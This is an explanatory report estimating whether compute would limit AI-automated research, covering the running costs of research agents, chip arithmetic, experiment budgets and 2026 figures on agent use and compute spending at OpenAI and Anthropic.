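# Would automated AI research be limited by compute?

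## The question, and what an AI company uses compute for

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to improve AI by proposing methods, writing code, running experiments and interpreting results. A research agent is a system that carries out such tasks over many steps. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August 2026. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time. Agents need computing power, or compute, to run, and additional compute to test their ideas, because researchers mostly find out whether a change to an AI system works by training a model with it and measuring the result.

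Suppose a company had an AI researcher as capable as its best employees and, because it is software, started a million copies. Research might go a million times faster, or the copies might produce many proposals and then wait for chips to test them. A million copies is plausible. Leading developers employ thousands of researchers, but Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that a single leading developer's chips could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's.

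The answer matters most for software progress, meaning improvement in AI from better algorithms, data and code on the same hardware. New chips and data centres take years to build, but a company can use a better model for research almost as soon as it exists, and that research can help produce the next model. If this feedback loop were strong enough, software progress would accelerate without any additional hardware, which the literature calls a software intelligence explosion. A compute bottleneck could prevent this. Research labour, the thinking and coding that go into research, would be abundant, but adding more would help little without more compute.

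### One research cycle

In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) recorded how eight researchers described their work. Their accounts share a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. One researcher, for example, had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention. Attention is the part of a language model that computes how each piece of a text relates to the others. Sparse attention skips many of those comparisons to save computation, which can lower the model's quality.

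The cycle begins with an idea, in this case a new rule for which comparisons to skip. The next step is to write and debug the code. Owen's interviewees said that coming up with ideas was quick and that coding and debugging were slow. Neither step takes much compute when people do it, but an AI agent needs inference (running a trained model to produce output) for both.

Next, as a small test, the researcher trains a small model with the new rule, or adapts an existing one, and compares it with a model that lacks the change. Experiments start to use many chips at this stage, and a single run may be inconclusive. One interviewee wondered whether a failed test by an agent would be evidence against the method at all, since the agent might have made a mistake in the code.

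If the small test goes well, researchers repeat it with larger models. Results on small models don't always predict results on large ones. Another interviewee described training methods that had never worked on small models but now work at large scale. Larger tests use more compute, so a company tries far fewer ideas at large scale. The ideas that still work go into a training run for one of the company's main models, along with many other changes. OpenAI's description of its own process also includes writing evaluations, building the infrastructure for large-scale tests, and catching bugs and unsafe behaviour during training. OpenAI says a failure at any of these points can hold up the whole research loop.

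*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, divides the work more finely. It sorts more than sixty research tasks into six categories: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. "Run" includes training runs, experiments and keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and it uses most of the compute when humans do the research. When agents do the research, all six categories use compute, because deciding and analysing also require inference. Automation therefore shifts part of the cost of research from salaries to compute. The shift has been uneven so far. When OpenAI classified its agents' output under Epoch's categories, every kind of research activity had grown between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output.

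### Four uses of the same chips

Training compute is used for the final training runs that produce the models a company releases. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas before and apart from those runs. The company also needs compute for inference, both to run research agents and to run its released models for customers. Research compute is experiment compute plus the compute used for research agents' inference.

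Published figures often use different categories. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use "R&D compute" for a wider category that includes the final training run. It also covers experiments at various scales, generating synthetic data (training material that models write), and training models that are never released. Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, separates R&D compute from non-R&D compute and counts serving customers as non-R&D. Neither breakdown shows how much is spent on running research agents. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat training, experiments and research inference as separate inputs, but they found no public data on the share of research spending that goes to inference.

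An episode at OpenAI gives some idea of how readily chips can be moved from one use to another. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical capabilities for cyberattack. OpenAI then examined its reinforcement learning work, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. In the week after the restriction, the allocation of chips to Astra-class models for this work fell by a further 59.2 percent. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the decline. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run. These figures cover only shifts between research projects, so they do not show how easily a company would take chips away from its customers.

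Serving customers differs from the other uses of compute because it also brings in money to pay for chips. The model by Cunningham and colleagues includes a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, the revenue buys more compute, and the compute helps produce better AI. Within a few months, a company's stock of chips changes little, so chips used to serve customers are unavailable for research. Over several years, revenue from those customers may pay for a much larger stock.

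### Tokens, FLOP and chip-hours

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Many models use only some of their parameters, called the active parameters, for any one token. FLOP are floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Generating one token takes roughly 2 FLOP for each active parameter. Epoch AI estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) that OpenAI's GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, which implies 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token.

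A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour. To convert FLOP into dollars, Denain and Wu divide the total by the FLOP that one chip performs in an hour, then multiply by the price of a chip-hour. A chip's hourly FLOP is its peak speed per second, times 3,600, times its utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed achieved in practice. For Nvidia's H800 chip, they use a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a utilisation of 15 to 35 percent in the main phase of training, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. For example, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP at 25 percent utilisation would take about 1.1 million chip-hours and cost about $2.2 million at $2 per hour.

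Experiments tend to achieve lower utilisation than final training runs, because jobs fail, researchers stop to debug, and chips sit idle between tests. A dollar spent on experiments therefore buys fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on final training, so a company's split of spending between the two differs slightly from its split of computation.

### Three ways in which compute could be the limit

The claim that compute limits automated research can mean that a company cannot afford to run the agents. Whether it can depends on how many agents it runs, how many tokens each uses per day and what a token costs, compared with what the company already spends on training and research. This was a concern early on, and the difficulties that Owen's interviewees foresaw in 2024 included the compute that agents would need, particularly agents that ran their own experiments.

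A company with affordable agents could still lack compute for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe AI research as a product of cognitive labour and research compute, and point out that the bottleneck objection depends on the two being complements, so that more of one is of limited use without more of the other. How much compute limits research then depends largely on how large experiments have to be. A fixed stock of chips allows fewer and fewer useful experiments if they must grow in step with the largest training runs, but it allows many more if researchers can extrapolate from small tests. Better algorithms also allow more experiments, because halving the compute needed to train a model of a given ability lets a company run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Chan and colleagues regard the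 evidence on the size of experiments as unsettled.

Chan and colleagues list long processes as an obstacle separate from compute, and name training runs, which can last three months or more, as the most significant. But more chips can shorten a run. The illustrative run of 1.1 million chip-hours would take about 47 days on 1,000 chips and under five days on 10,000, if the work divided perfectly among them. In practice, companies have used both more chips and more time. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and expected the growth to end around 2027, because runs of more than about nine months make poor economic sense. A company might avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one from the start. Chan and colleagues consider this possible but do not know how far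 it could go.

A company can hit one of these limits without hitting the others. Its agents could take little compute to run while it had too little compute for experiments, or it could have plenty of chips for experiments and still wait months for the model that would use the results.

### A limit on speed and a limit on acceleration

A fixed stock of compute can limit how fast research goes. As an invented example, suppose that a round of research takes ten days. People spend eight of them on design, coding and debugging while the chips sit idle, and the experiments take the other two. If agents did the eight days' work instantly, each round would take two days, so research would go five times faster and the chips would be busy around the clock. Adding a million more agents wouldn't speed it up further unless they found ways to learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments.

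Whether research then stays at that speed is disputed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) presents the disagreement as an exchange between an advocate of the software intelligence explosion and a sceptic. The advocate grants that companies will eventually make their experiments as efficient as they can, but expects progress to continue very fast after that. The sceptic answers that each new idea takes more experiments to find than the last, so progress slows if compute is held constant, however fast it was at its peak.

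In a second invented example, human researchers double the efficiency of AI software once a year. Agents then make research five times faster, so the next doubling takes 73 days. Later doublings may each take longer than 73 days, the same time or less.

| Time for each later doubling | Doublings completed after 12 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent longer than the one before | 4 | 5 |
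| The same | 5 | 7 |
| 10 percent shorter than the one before | 6 | 13 |

All three cases start with the same fivefold gain and are still close together after a year. A report that agents have made research five times faster is therefore weak evidence about whether the loop will keep accelerating.

Cunningham and colleagues use the term self-sustaining acceleration only for cases where AI systems can keep speeding up progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. They add that this acceleration may not last, because agents may be good at improving only some parts of an AI system, and some parts have little room for improvement. For example, if the programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip run at 50 percent efficiency, agents can at most double that efficiency. Progress may then surge and stall until agents also speed up work on the parts that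 hold the system back.

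## What a million research agents would cost to run

An outsider can estimate the cost of running a research agent from the prices developers charge for their models or from the number of chips needed to run a model. For example, an agent that writes 50 tokens a second without a break would write 1.58 billion tokens in a year. It would work 8,760 hours, more than four times the roughly 2,000 hours a year of a full-time job.

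### The cost at list prices

OpenAI charges $20 per million tokens of text that its GPT-5.6 Sol model writes. At that price, one agent's output costs about $31,500 a year, and a million agents' output costs $31.5 billion. GPT-6 Sol costs half as much per token, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, costs two and a half times as much.

Output is the smaller part of the bill, because agents read much more than they write. At each step, the model writes a short instruction, such as a command to run a test, and a program carries it out and returns the result. The model then receives the whole history of the task so far, including that result, and writes the next instruction. Servers cache their earlier calculations on this history so that they don't have to repeat them, and OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached tokens. Even at that price, an agent that rereads 100,000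 cached tokens for every 500 it writes would read 315 billion cached tokens in a year, which would cost four times as much as its output.

| Model | One agent for a year, output only | One agent for a year, with rereading | A million agents for a year, with rereading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $15,800 | $78,800 | $79 billion |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $31,500 | $157,700 | $158 billion |
| GPT-6 Astra | $78,800 | $394,200 | $394 billion |

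OpenAI has reportedly considered selling research agents at prices in this range. TweakTown's *OpenAI's AI agent workforce is coming* cites a report of an agent with PhD-level research knowledge priced at up to $20,000 a month, or $240,000 a year.

Heavy use can cost more than the table suggests. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) recorded coding agents used by employees of SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry. In the released sample, the median request had 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. The median pause between requests, mostly while a tool ran, was 3.84 seconds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $12.50 per million tokens for adding new text to the cache. If the cache covers 95 percent of the input, as is typical of this kind of work, a request of this size would cost about 25 cents on Astra, with only two cents of that for output. An agent that writes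 at 50 tokens a second and pauses for its tools would send a request about every 13 seconds, which would cost about $610,000 a year.

SemiAnalysis's own bill was higher still, at more than $3 million for 3.4 million requests, or about 88 cents each, across several models with different prices. Medians probably understate the average cost, since a few requests are far longer than the rest. Long pauses also add to the bill, because Anthropic's cache keeps a history for only five minutes by default, after which the servers must process it again.

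For comparison, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. Under the table's assumptions, a million Astra agents would cost about ten times as much per year. OpenAI halves its prices for work that can wait, which would lower the cost to about five times Anthropic's spending.

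### The cost in chips

A developer running its own model would pay for chips rather than list prices. Suppose the model has 100 billion active parameters, within the range Epoch AI estimated for GPT-5. Each token then takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, and an agent writing 50 tokens a second needs 10¹³ FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2024, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (Dean 2025, *Compute Forecast*). If the model achieves 10 percent of that peak, one H100 can run ten agents, and 100,000 H100s can run a million. At $2 per chip-hour, within the range Denain and Wu used for a similar chip, a million agents would cost about $1.75 billion a year, or $1,750 each.

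Utilisation is low because, to produce each token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters and the agent's cached history from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of 5 to 30 percent when it estimated OpenAI's capacity in October 2025, which would mean 5 to 30 agents per H100. Chips also run faster with less precise numbers. Dean's figure is for 16-bit numbers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives nearly twice that speed for 8-bit numbers, which would nearly double the number of agents per chip at the same utilisation.

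Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's total output gives a similar result. Epoch estimated that OpenAI had inference capacity equivalent to 480,000 H100s and produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. About 4.4 million agents writing 50 tokens a second would produce the same output, or roughly nine agents per chip. This is a partial check on the chip arithmetic, because the output figure is based partly on the number of chips and partly on the number of messages ChatGPT sends.

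### Why list prices are so much higher

The two estimates of an agent's annual cost, $1,750 in chips and $394,200 at Astra's list price, differ by a factor of more than 200. One reason is that the chip estimate leaves out input. Caching avoids most of the work of rereading, but even at a 95 percent cache rate, the median request that Quilici and colleagues recorded leaves about 7,100 input tokens to process, 16 times as many as the model writes in reply. Processing both input and output at one request every 13 seconds takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, twelve times the original figure. Chips process input more efficiently than output because they can handle many input tokens at once. At 30 percent utilisation, an H100 would serve two or three such agents, and each would cost about $7,000 a year.

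Memory is another limit, since each agent's history takes up space while the agent works. Quilici and colleagues replayed recorded sessions on eight Nvidia B200 chips running DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters. The chips' fast memory had room for about 22 million tokens of history. With 196 sessions running at once, 73 percent of the input was already in fast memory and nearly 20 percent was in slower memory. Eight B300 chips, which have 50 percent more fast memory, had room for 43 million tokens. With 384 sessions running at once, 91 percent of the input was already in their fast memory. Reloading history from slower memory is still much faster than recalculating it. On one AMD system, reloading 32,000 tokens took about 0.32 seconds, while recalculating them took about 2.5 seconds.

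The B200 test amounts to about 25 sessions per chip. Dean puts the B200 at 2.5 times the speed of an H100, so this is roughly ten sessions per H100, or half of what the FLOP calculation gives for a model of that size. The real difference may be larger, because the sessions spent part of their time waiting for tools and didn't necessarily run at 50 tokens a second. Results would also differ for other agent uses, which *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes as varying substantially in how much computation they need relative to memory speed and size.

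Astra may also be much larger than the model in the chip calculation. But even if it had a trillion active parameters, ten times as many as that model, an agent with the recorded pattern of requests would cost about $70,000 a year in chips. The same agent costs about $610,000 at Astra's list price, nearly nine times as much. The difference has to cover memory limits and idle chips, as well as staff, earlier research and profit. Prices also follow the amount of computation only loosely. OpenAI charges four times as much for the same tokens in its fast mode as in its discounted batch service.

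The chip estimate is the better guide to what agents cost a company with idle chips. A company that has to turn customers away to run agents loses what those customers would have paid, so its real cost is closer to the list price.

### Agents and training runs

An agent needs 10¹³ FLOP per second, or about 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP a year, again not counting input. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes as many operations as running 1.6 million agents for a year. The size of that training run is an assumption, somewhat larger than the 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP Dean estimated for OpenAI's main pre-training run of 2024.

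Training uses chips more efficiently than agents do, so the chip time for a training run would support fewer agents than you would expect from its operation count. At 25 percent utilisation, the run would occupy about 63,000 H100s for a year, or about 250,000 for three months. At ten agents per chip, the same chip time would run about 630,000 agents for a year.

The 250,000 chips that a company needs to finish training in three months could afterwards run 2.5 million agents at once. Training clusters are also growing. Epoch AI finds that training costs are rising by a factor of 3.5 a year. Unless models grow as fast as the clusters that train them, each new cluster will be able to run more copies of its model than the last.

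### Published estimates of agent numbers

Epoch AI's study of OpenAI produced the best-documented count of digital workers so far. It divided OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day by the number of tokens that match a person's working day, which it estimated in two ways. People think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which implies 80 million digital workers. The second estimate used software tasks collected by METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on tasks that take people an hour, which implies 2.4 to 24 million workers.

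Combining these methods, Epoch AI estimated about 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. These workers could do only tasks that AI can already do. Epoch AI also estimated that leading developers had about 10,000 employees in total, so even the bottom of the interval is far larger than their human workforce. Estimates based on the human brain are lower. If running a brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the same chips could support only about 100,000 workers.

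Dean's April 2025 forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. In the forecast, a leading company runs 300,000 copies of its research model in early 2027, at 230 tokens a second each, and 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second by the end of the year. Total output depends on speed as well as the number of copies, so the early-2027 copies would match about 1.4 million agents at 50 tokens a second, and the late-2027 copies about 5 million.

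Dean also shows how a company can run fewer agents at higher speed. He imagines 1,000 specialised inference chips, each as fast as 100 H100s, running a model with 10 trillion parameters. With one copy of the model's parameters on every chip, each chip could hold the histories of about 440 agents, so 440,000 agents would run at 45 tokens a second. If the company instead spread each copy over ten chips and used it to serve only ten agents, 1,000 agents would run at 1,350 tokens a second. Each agent would be 30 times faster, but total output would fall by a factor of about 15. This trade-off matters for research tasks that agents can't divide among themselves.

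Dean gave his figures from memory without calculating them, and his larger counts look too high. Running 440,000 agents at 45 tokens a second on a 10-trillion-parameter model takes about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. That is nearly the peak speed of his 1,000 chips, if chips run four times faster with the 4-bit numbers he assumes than with 16-bit numbers. At Epoch AI's range of 5 to 30 percent utilisation, the chips could run between 22,000 and 130,000 agents.

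A newer report from October 2026, summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, found that the memory shipped worldwide through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on leading models, or billions on efficient open models. This is broadly consistent with Chan and colleagues' estimate of millions for a single leading developer. The newer estimate is based on memory supply, tests of how many users a chip can serve, and the hourly cost of agents.

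### Chips for the agents' experiments

If each of the million agents also gets one H100 for its experiments, the experiments need a million H100s, ten times as many as the 100,000 that run the agents. At $2 per chip-hour, the chips for experiments cost $17.5 billion a year, compared with $1.75 billion for those that run the agents. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in total in October 2025, including the chips that served its customers.

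One H100 per agent also provides little compute for experiments. At 25 percent utilisation, an H100 performs about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year, less than 1 percent of the 10²⁴ FLOP training run in the earlier example. A thousand agents could pool their chips and complete that run in 47 days, but they would share one result and have no chips for anything else in the meantime. Agents that shared chips this way would have plenty of time to plan each experiment and study its result.

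Adding agents to a fixed stock makes the shortage worse. Suppose a company devoted 1.1 million H100s entirely to research agents and their experiments:

| Agents | H100s running agents | H100s left for experiments | Experiment H100s per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 5 million | 500,000 | 600,000 | 0.12 |
| 10 million | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.01 |

The company could run ten million agents, but each would have only a hundredth of a chip to test its ideas. It would probably stop adding agents long before it ran out of chips to run them. Dean used the same reasoning to forecast that, at the end of 2027, the leading company will use 35 percent of its compute for experiments and 6 percent to run research agents. He kept the agents' share at 6 percent because research labour would already be abundant and more agents would take compute away from experiments.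 With the equivalent of 15 million H100s in total, each of his 600,000 copies would have almost nine H100s for experiments and use about one and a half to run. Dean called this part of the forecast a best guess.

The ten-to-one ratio depends on the low chip estimate of running costs. An H100 costs $17,500 a year at $2 an hour, so experiments cost more than the agents only if an agent costs less than that to run. At $7,000 per agent, the estimate that includes new input, experiments cost two and a half times as much as the agents. At Astra's list price with rereading, an agent costs $394,200 a year, enough to rent more than 22 H100s, and the agents would be the larger expense. A company that could use the same chips to serve customers at list prices might therefore find the agents expensive too.

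### Model size, reasoning length and falling prices

Each agent has one H100 for experiments, so if one H100 can run N agents, there are N experiment chips for every chip that runs agents. Each row here changes only the assumptions listed in it.

| Assumption | Agents per H100 |
|---|---|
| 100 billion active parameters, 50 tokens a second, 10 percent utilisation | 10 |
| 300 billion active parameters | 3.3 |
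| 1 trillion active parameters | 1 |
| 500 tokens a second | 1 |
| 5 percent utilisation | 5 |
| 30 percent utilisation | 30 |
| Recorded requests, including new input, at 30 percent utilisation | 2.5 |

If the model has a trillion active parameters, or the agents run at ten times the speed, running them takes as many chips as their experiments. A model of the size Dean expected for early 2027, with roughly 10 trillion active parameters, would need ten H100s per agent at 50 tokens a second. Running very large or very fast models could therefore take more chips than the experiments. Developers have partly avoided this by keeping the number of active parameters low. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion parameters, but only 49 billion are active, so it needs much less arithmetic than its size suggests, although all 1.6 trillion still take up memory.

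An agent that reasons for longer does less work per hour but costs the same per hour. At 50 tokens a second, an agent writes 180,000 tokens an hour. That is nearly two hours of human work if each hour of that work takes 100,000 tokens, or about 11 minutes if it takes a million. A million agents could therefore equal 1.8 million people or 180,000, counting only the hours when people are at work. Agents that reason for longer before each experiment also run fewer experiments, so a larger share of the compute for each result goes to inference.

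The price of any given level of AI ability has fallen quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for leading models, on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated a faster fall, by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023. At these rates, work that costs $394,200 on Astra today would cost between $30,000 and $79,000 in a year. Research agents may not follow the same trend, because Epoch AI also found that prices fell at different rates for different tasks, and none of these tests measures months of open-ended research.

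A company that always uses its best model gets less of this saving. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the progress on benchmarks came from using more expensive models. Astra costs two and a half times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, so it would have to use less than 40 percent as many tokens to cost less per task. OpenAI says it trained Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and retries.

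As agents need less compute, experiments take up a larger share of the total compute. If better software cut the compute each agent needs by a factor of ten, a million agents would run on 10,000 H100s instead of 100,000, but the same experiments would still need a million H100s.

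## How AI companies divide their compute today

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on the agents their researchers run, but neither publishes a full breakdown of its compute. Epoch AI has estimated a breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 compute, and Anthropic disclosed some of its costs in October 2026, as it prepared to sell shares to the public.

### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday in mid-August, or about 25 hours of running time. The investor Tunguz (2026) suggests the ratio may simply reflect an AI working 24 hours a day while a person works eight.

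Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked. By October, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), agents were running for 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5 at the start of the comparison. That is about 46 hours, equivalent to nearly two agents running continuously for each researcher.

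Researchers run several agents at once for part of the day. According to Tunguz, the typical researcher ran four agents in parallel in August. If those four ran for 25 hours in total, each would have run for about six hours. OpenAI counts the most agents each researcher runs at once each day, including subagents, which are agents that other agents start. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth ran at least 16.

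OpenAI also reports how much its researchers' agents would cost at API prices, the list prices that outside developers pay. The figures are all from 2026. The late March figure comes from Tunguz, the July figure from Finance.ua's *OpenAI раскрыла, сколько ее исследователи тратят на ИИ-агентов для программирования*, and the mid-August figures from OpenAI's September report. The last two rows come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

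| Date in 2026 | Median researcher, per day | 90th percentile, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | $14 | no figure |
| July | $162 | no figure |
| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

A tenth of researchers used $23,000 or more in October, though that figure is sometimes described as a maximum. Median use rose about 170-fold between late March and October. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* fitted trends that allow the growth rate to change partway through, and found that total use had recently been doubling about once a month. Growth has become less even since then. Between September and October, the median rose by about 60 percent, while the 90th percentile more than doubled.

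Between mid-August and October, the agents' running time per researcher rose 1.8-fold, while median spending rose about fourfold. A switch to more expensive models, such as Astra, could explain part of the difference. Token counts don't rise just because a model is more expensive. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found that OpenAI's median researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. For the median employee in a legal role, the increase was 13-fold.

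The percentiles also give a minimum for average spending. If a tenth of researchers use at least $23,000 a day and another four tenths use at least $2,400, the average is at least $3,260, even if everyone else uses nothing. Dividing that by 46 hours gives about $71 per agent-hour, or more than $620,000 for an agent that runs all year. This is close to the $610,000 a year that an agent with SemiAnalysis's typical requests would cost on Astra. The match is approximate because the spending and running-time figures may cover different days and tools.

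Individual projects can be much cheaper per agent. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* describes a 30-day bill for about 100 agents run by Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI employee, with a team of three. The agents reviewed code, looked for security flaws and wrote fixes, mostly using GPT-5.5. They made 7.6 million requests, or one per agent every 34 seconds if they all ran throughout. At that rate of spending, each agent would cost about $159,000 a year. Steinberger said that turning off fast mode would have cut the monthly bill to about $300,000, or $36,500 per agent per year.

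None of these figures is OpenAI's own cost, which is probably a small fraction of the list price. They are better evidence of how heavily researchers use agents than of the agents' share of OpenAI's budget.

Researchers seem to value coding agents highly. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40 percent of their team's headcount or 30 percent of its compute. Taken at face value, these answers suggest that losing 30 percent of a team's compute would hurt about as much as losing 40 percent of its people, so compute was the scarcer of the two. But the question was hypothetical, and no team had to work with these cuts.

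OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments. The number per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest in data going back to January 2025. Use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rose over the same period, but so did the company's compute, and the published figures don't separate the two effects. OpenAI says compute limits progress and may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

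### Agents at Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, counts agents instead of hours. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. If all worked continuously, they would complete 90,000 agent-workdays every 24 hours. At OpenAI's October rate of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, that much work would correspond to nearly 16,000 researchers, more than the roughly 10,000 employees that Epoch AI estimated for all leading developers in 2025.

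Anthropic may run far more agents per researcher than OpenAI does, or it may count agents that spend much of their time waiting. Its monitoring data suggest waiting is at least part of the explanation. In August, Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions, each of which an automatic monitor had to approve before the agent could act. A billion decisions a month across 30,000 agents is about one per agent every 80 seconds. SemiAnalysis's coding agents would send a request about every 13 seconds if they wrote at 50 tokens a second. The comparison is rough because Anthropic may not count every request as a decision.

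### Anthropic's measure of compute

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures that every leading developer could publish: how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how the company allocates its compute.

Anthropic's compute measure separates model development from safety work. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), safety work here includes alignment (getting models to behave as intended), interpretability (working out how they operate internally) and evaluation. In a sample week, 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety. For AI-driven research and development, the share going to safety was about 12 percent.

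These percentages are broken down by the purpose of the work. An experiment on a new safety method and an agent writing code for it would both count as safety, so the percentages can't show how compute is split among agents, experiments and final training.

AI-driven work used at most about half of Anthropic's research and development compute that week, if Anthropic counts it within the total. Safety work used 6 percent of the total and 12 percent of the AI-driven part. If the AI-driven part had been more than half of the total, its safety work alone would have exceeded the 6 percent used by all safety work. The agents' inference may have used much less than half, because Anthropic may also count the experiments that agents launch as AI-driven work.

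A single week is also a small sample. A final training run can occupy a large part of a company's chips for months, so the safety share would probably look different in a week without one. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic calls its estimates conservative and says some safety research depends more on people than on compute.

### OpenAI's budget since 2024

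The most detailed breakdown of a leading company's compute is two years old. Epoch AI took OpenAI's total compute spending in 2024 from reports and separately estimated the cost of renting the chips for its final training runs. The estimate covered models released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. OpenAI owned few chips at the time, so its cloud bill covered nearly all of its compute.

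Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute, of which only about $500 million, or 10 percent, went to the final training runs of released models. The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments and other development work. Most of the spending on final runs went to GPT-4.5, whose run cost about $400 million according to Aigazine. OpenAI's total compute spending was about $7 billion, which leaves about $2 billion, presumably for serving users.

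The 10 percent figure depends on a narrow definition of final training. Epoch AI counted only the run that produced each released model. It counted large preparatory trial runs, and the training of models that OpenAI never released, as experiments. A broader definition would raise the share. Errors in Epoch AI's cost estimates matter less, because even if final training had cost twice as much, it would still have been only a fifth of R&D compute.

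Final training runs probably took a smaller share of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025. Epoch AI projected that the company's spending on R&D compute would rise to about $9 billion that year, while GPT-5, its main new model, used less compute for its final run than GPT-4.5 had. Epoch AI expected the next flagship model to use more again. It also compared final runs with R&D compute at other companies, and again found that final runs accounted for a minority.

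So even before agents did much of the research, human researchers spent most of their R&D compute on work other than final training. If agents produce ideas faster, they will mainly increase demand for compute for this other work. Better choices of experiment could also save the most there. Halving the cost of final training would have freed $250 million in 2024, while halving the cost of everything else in R&D would have freed $2.25 billion.

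OpenAI's compute budget has grown several times over since 2024. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The 2024 estimate does not show how the company divides this larger sum.

### Anthropic's costs in its share filing

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports. The figures come from Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus a US company must file before selling shares to the public. Anthropic published it on 26 October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Companies are legally liable for false statements in a prospectus, so its totals are more reliable than estimates based on press reports.

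Anthropic doesn't say how much of this spending went to research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates the amount by subtraction. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, and free access to Claude cost at most an estimated $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, about two thirds of the total, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. That internal use would include work unrelated to research, such as lawyers and sales staff using Claude.

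The share spent on paying customers fell from at most 44 percent in the first half of 2025 to at most 27 percent a year later, while revenue grew about 14-fold. Anthropic attributes part of the improvement in revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months earlier. Its stock of compute didn't rise and fall with demand within the period. When demand exceeds that stock, the company buys short-term capacity, which typically costs more.

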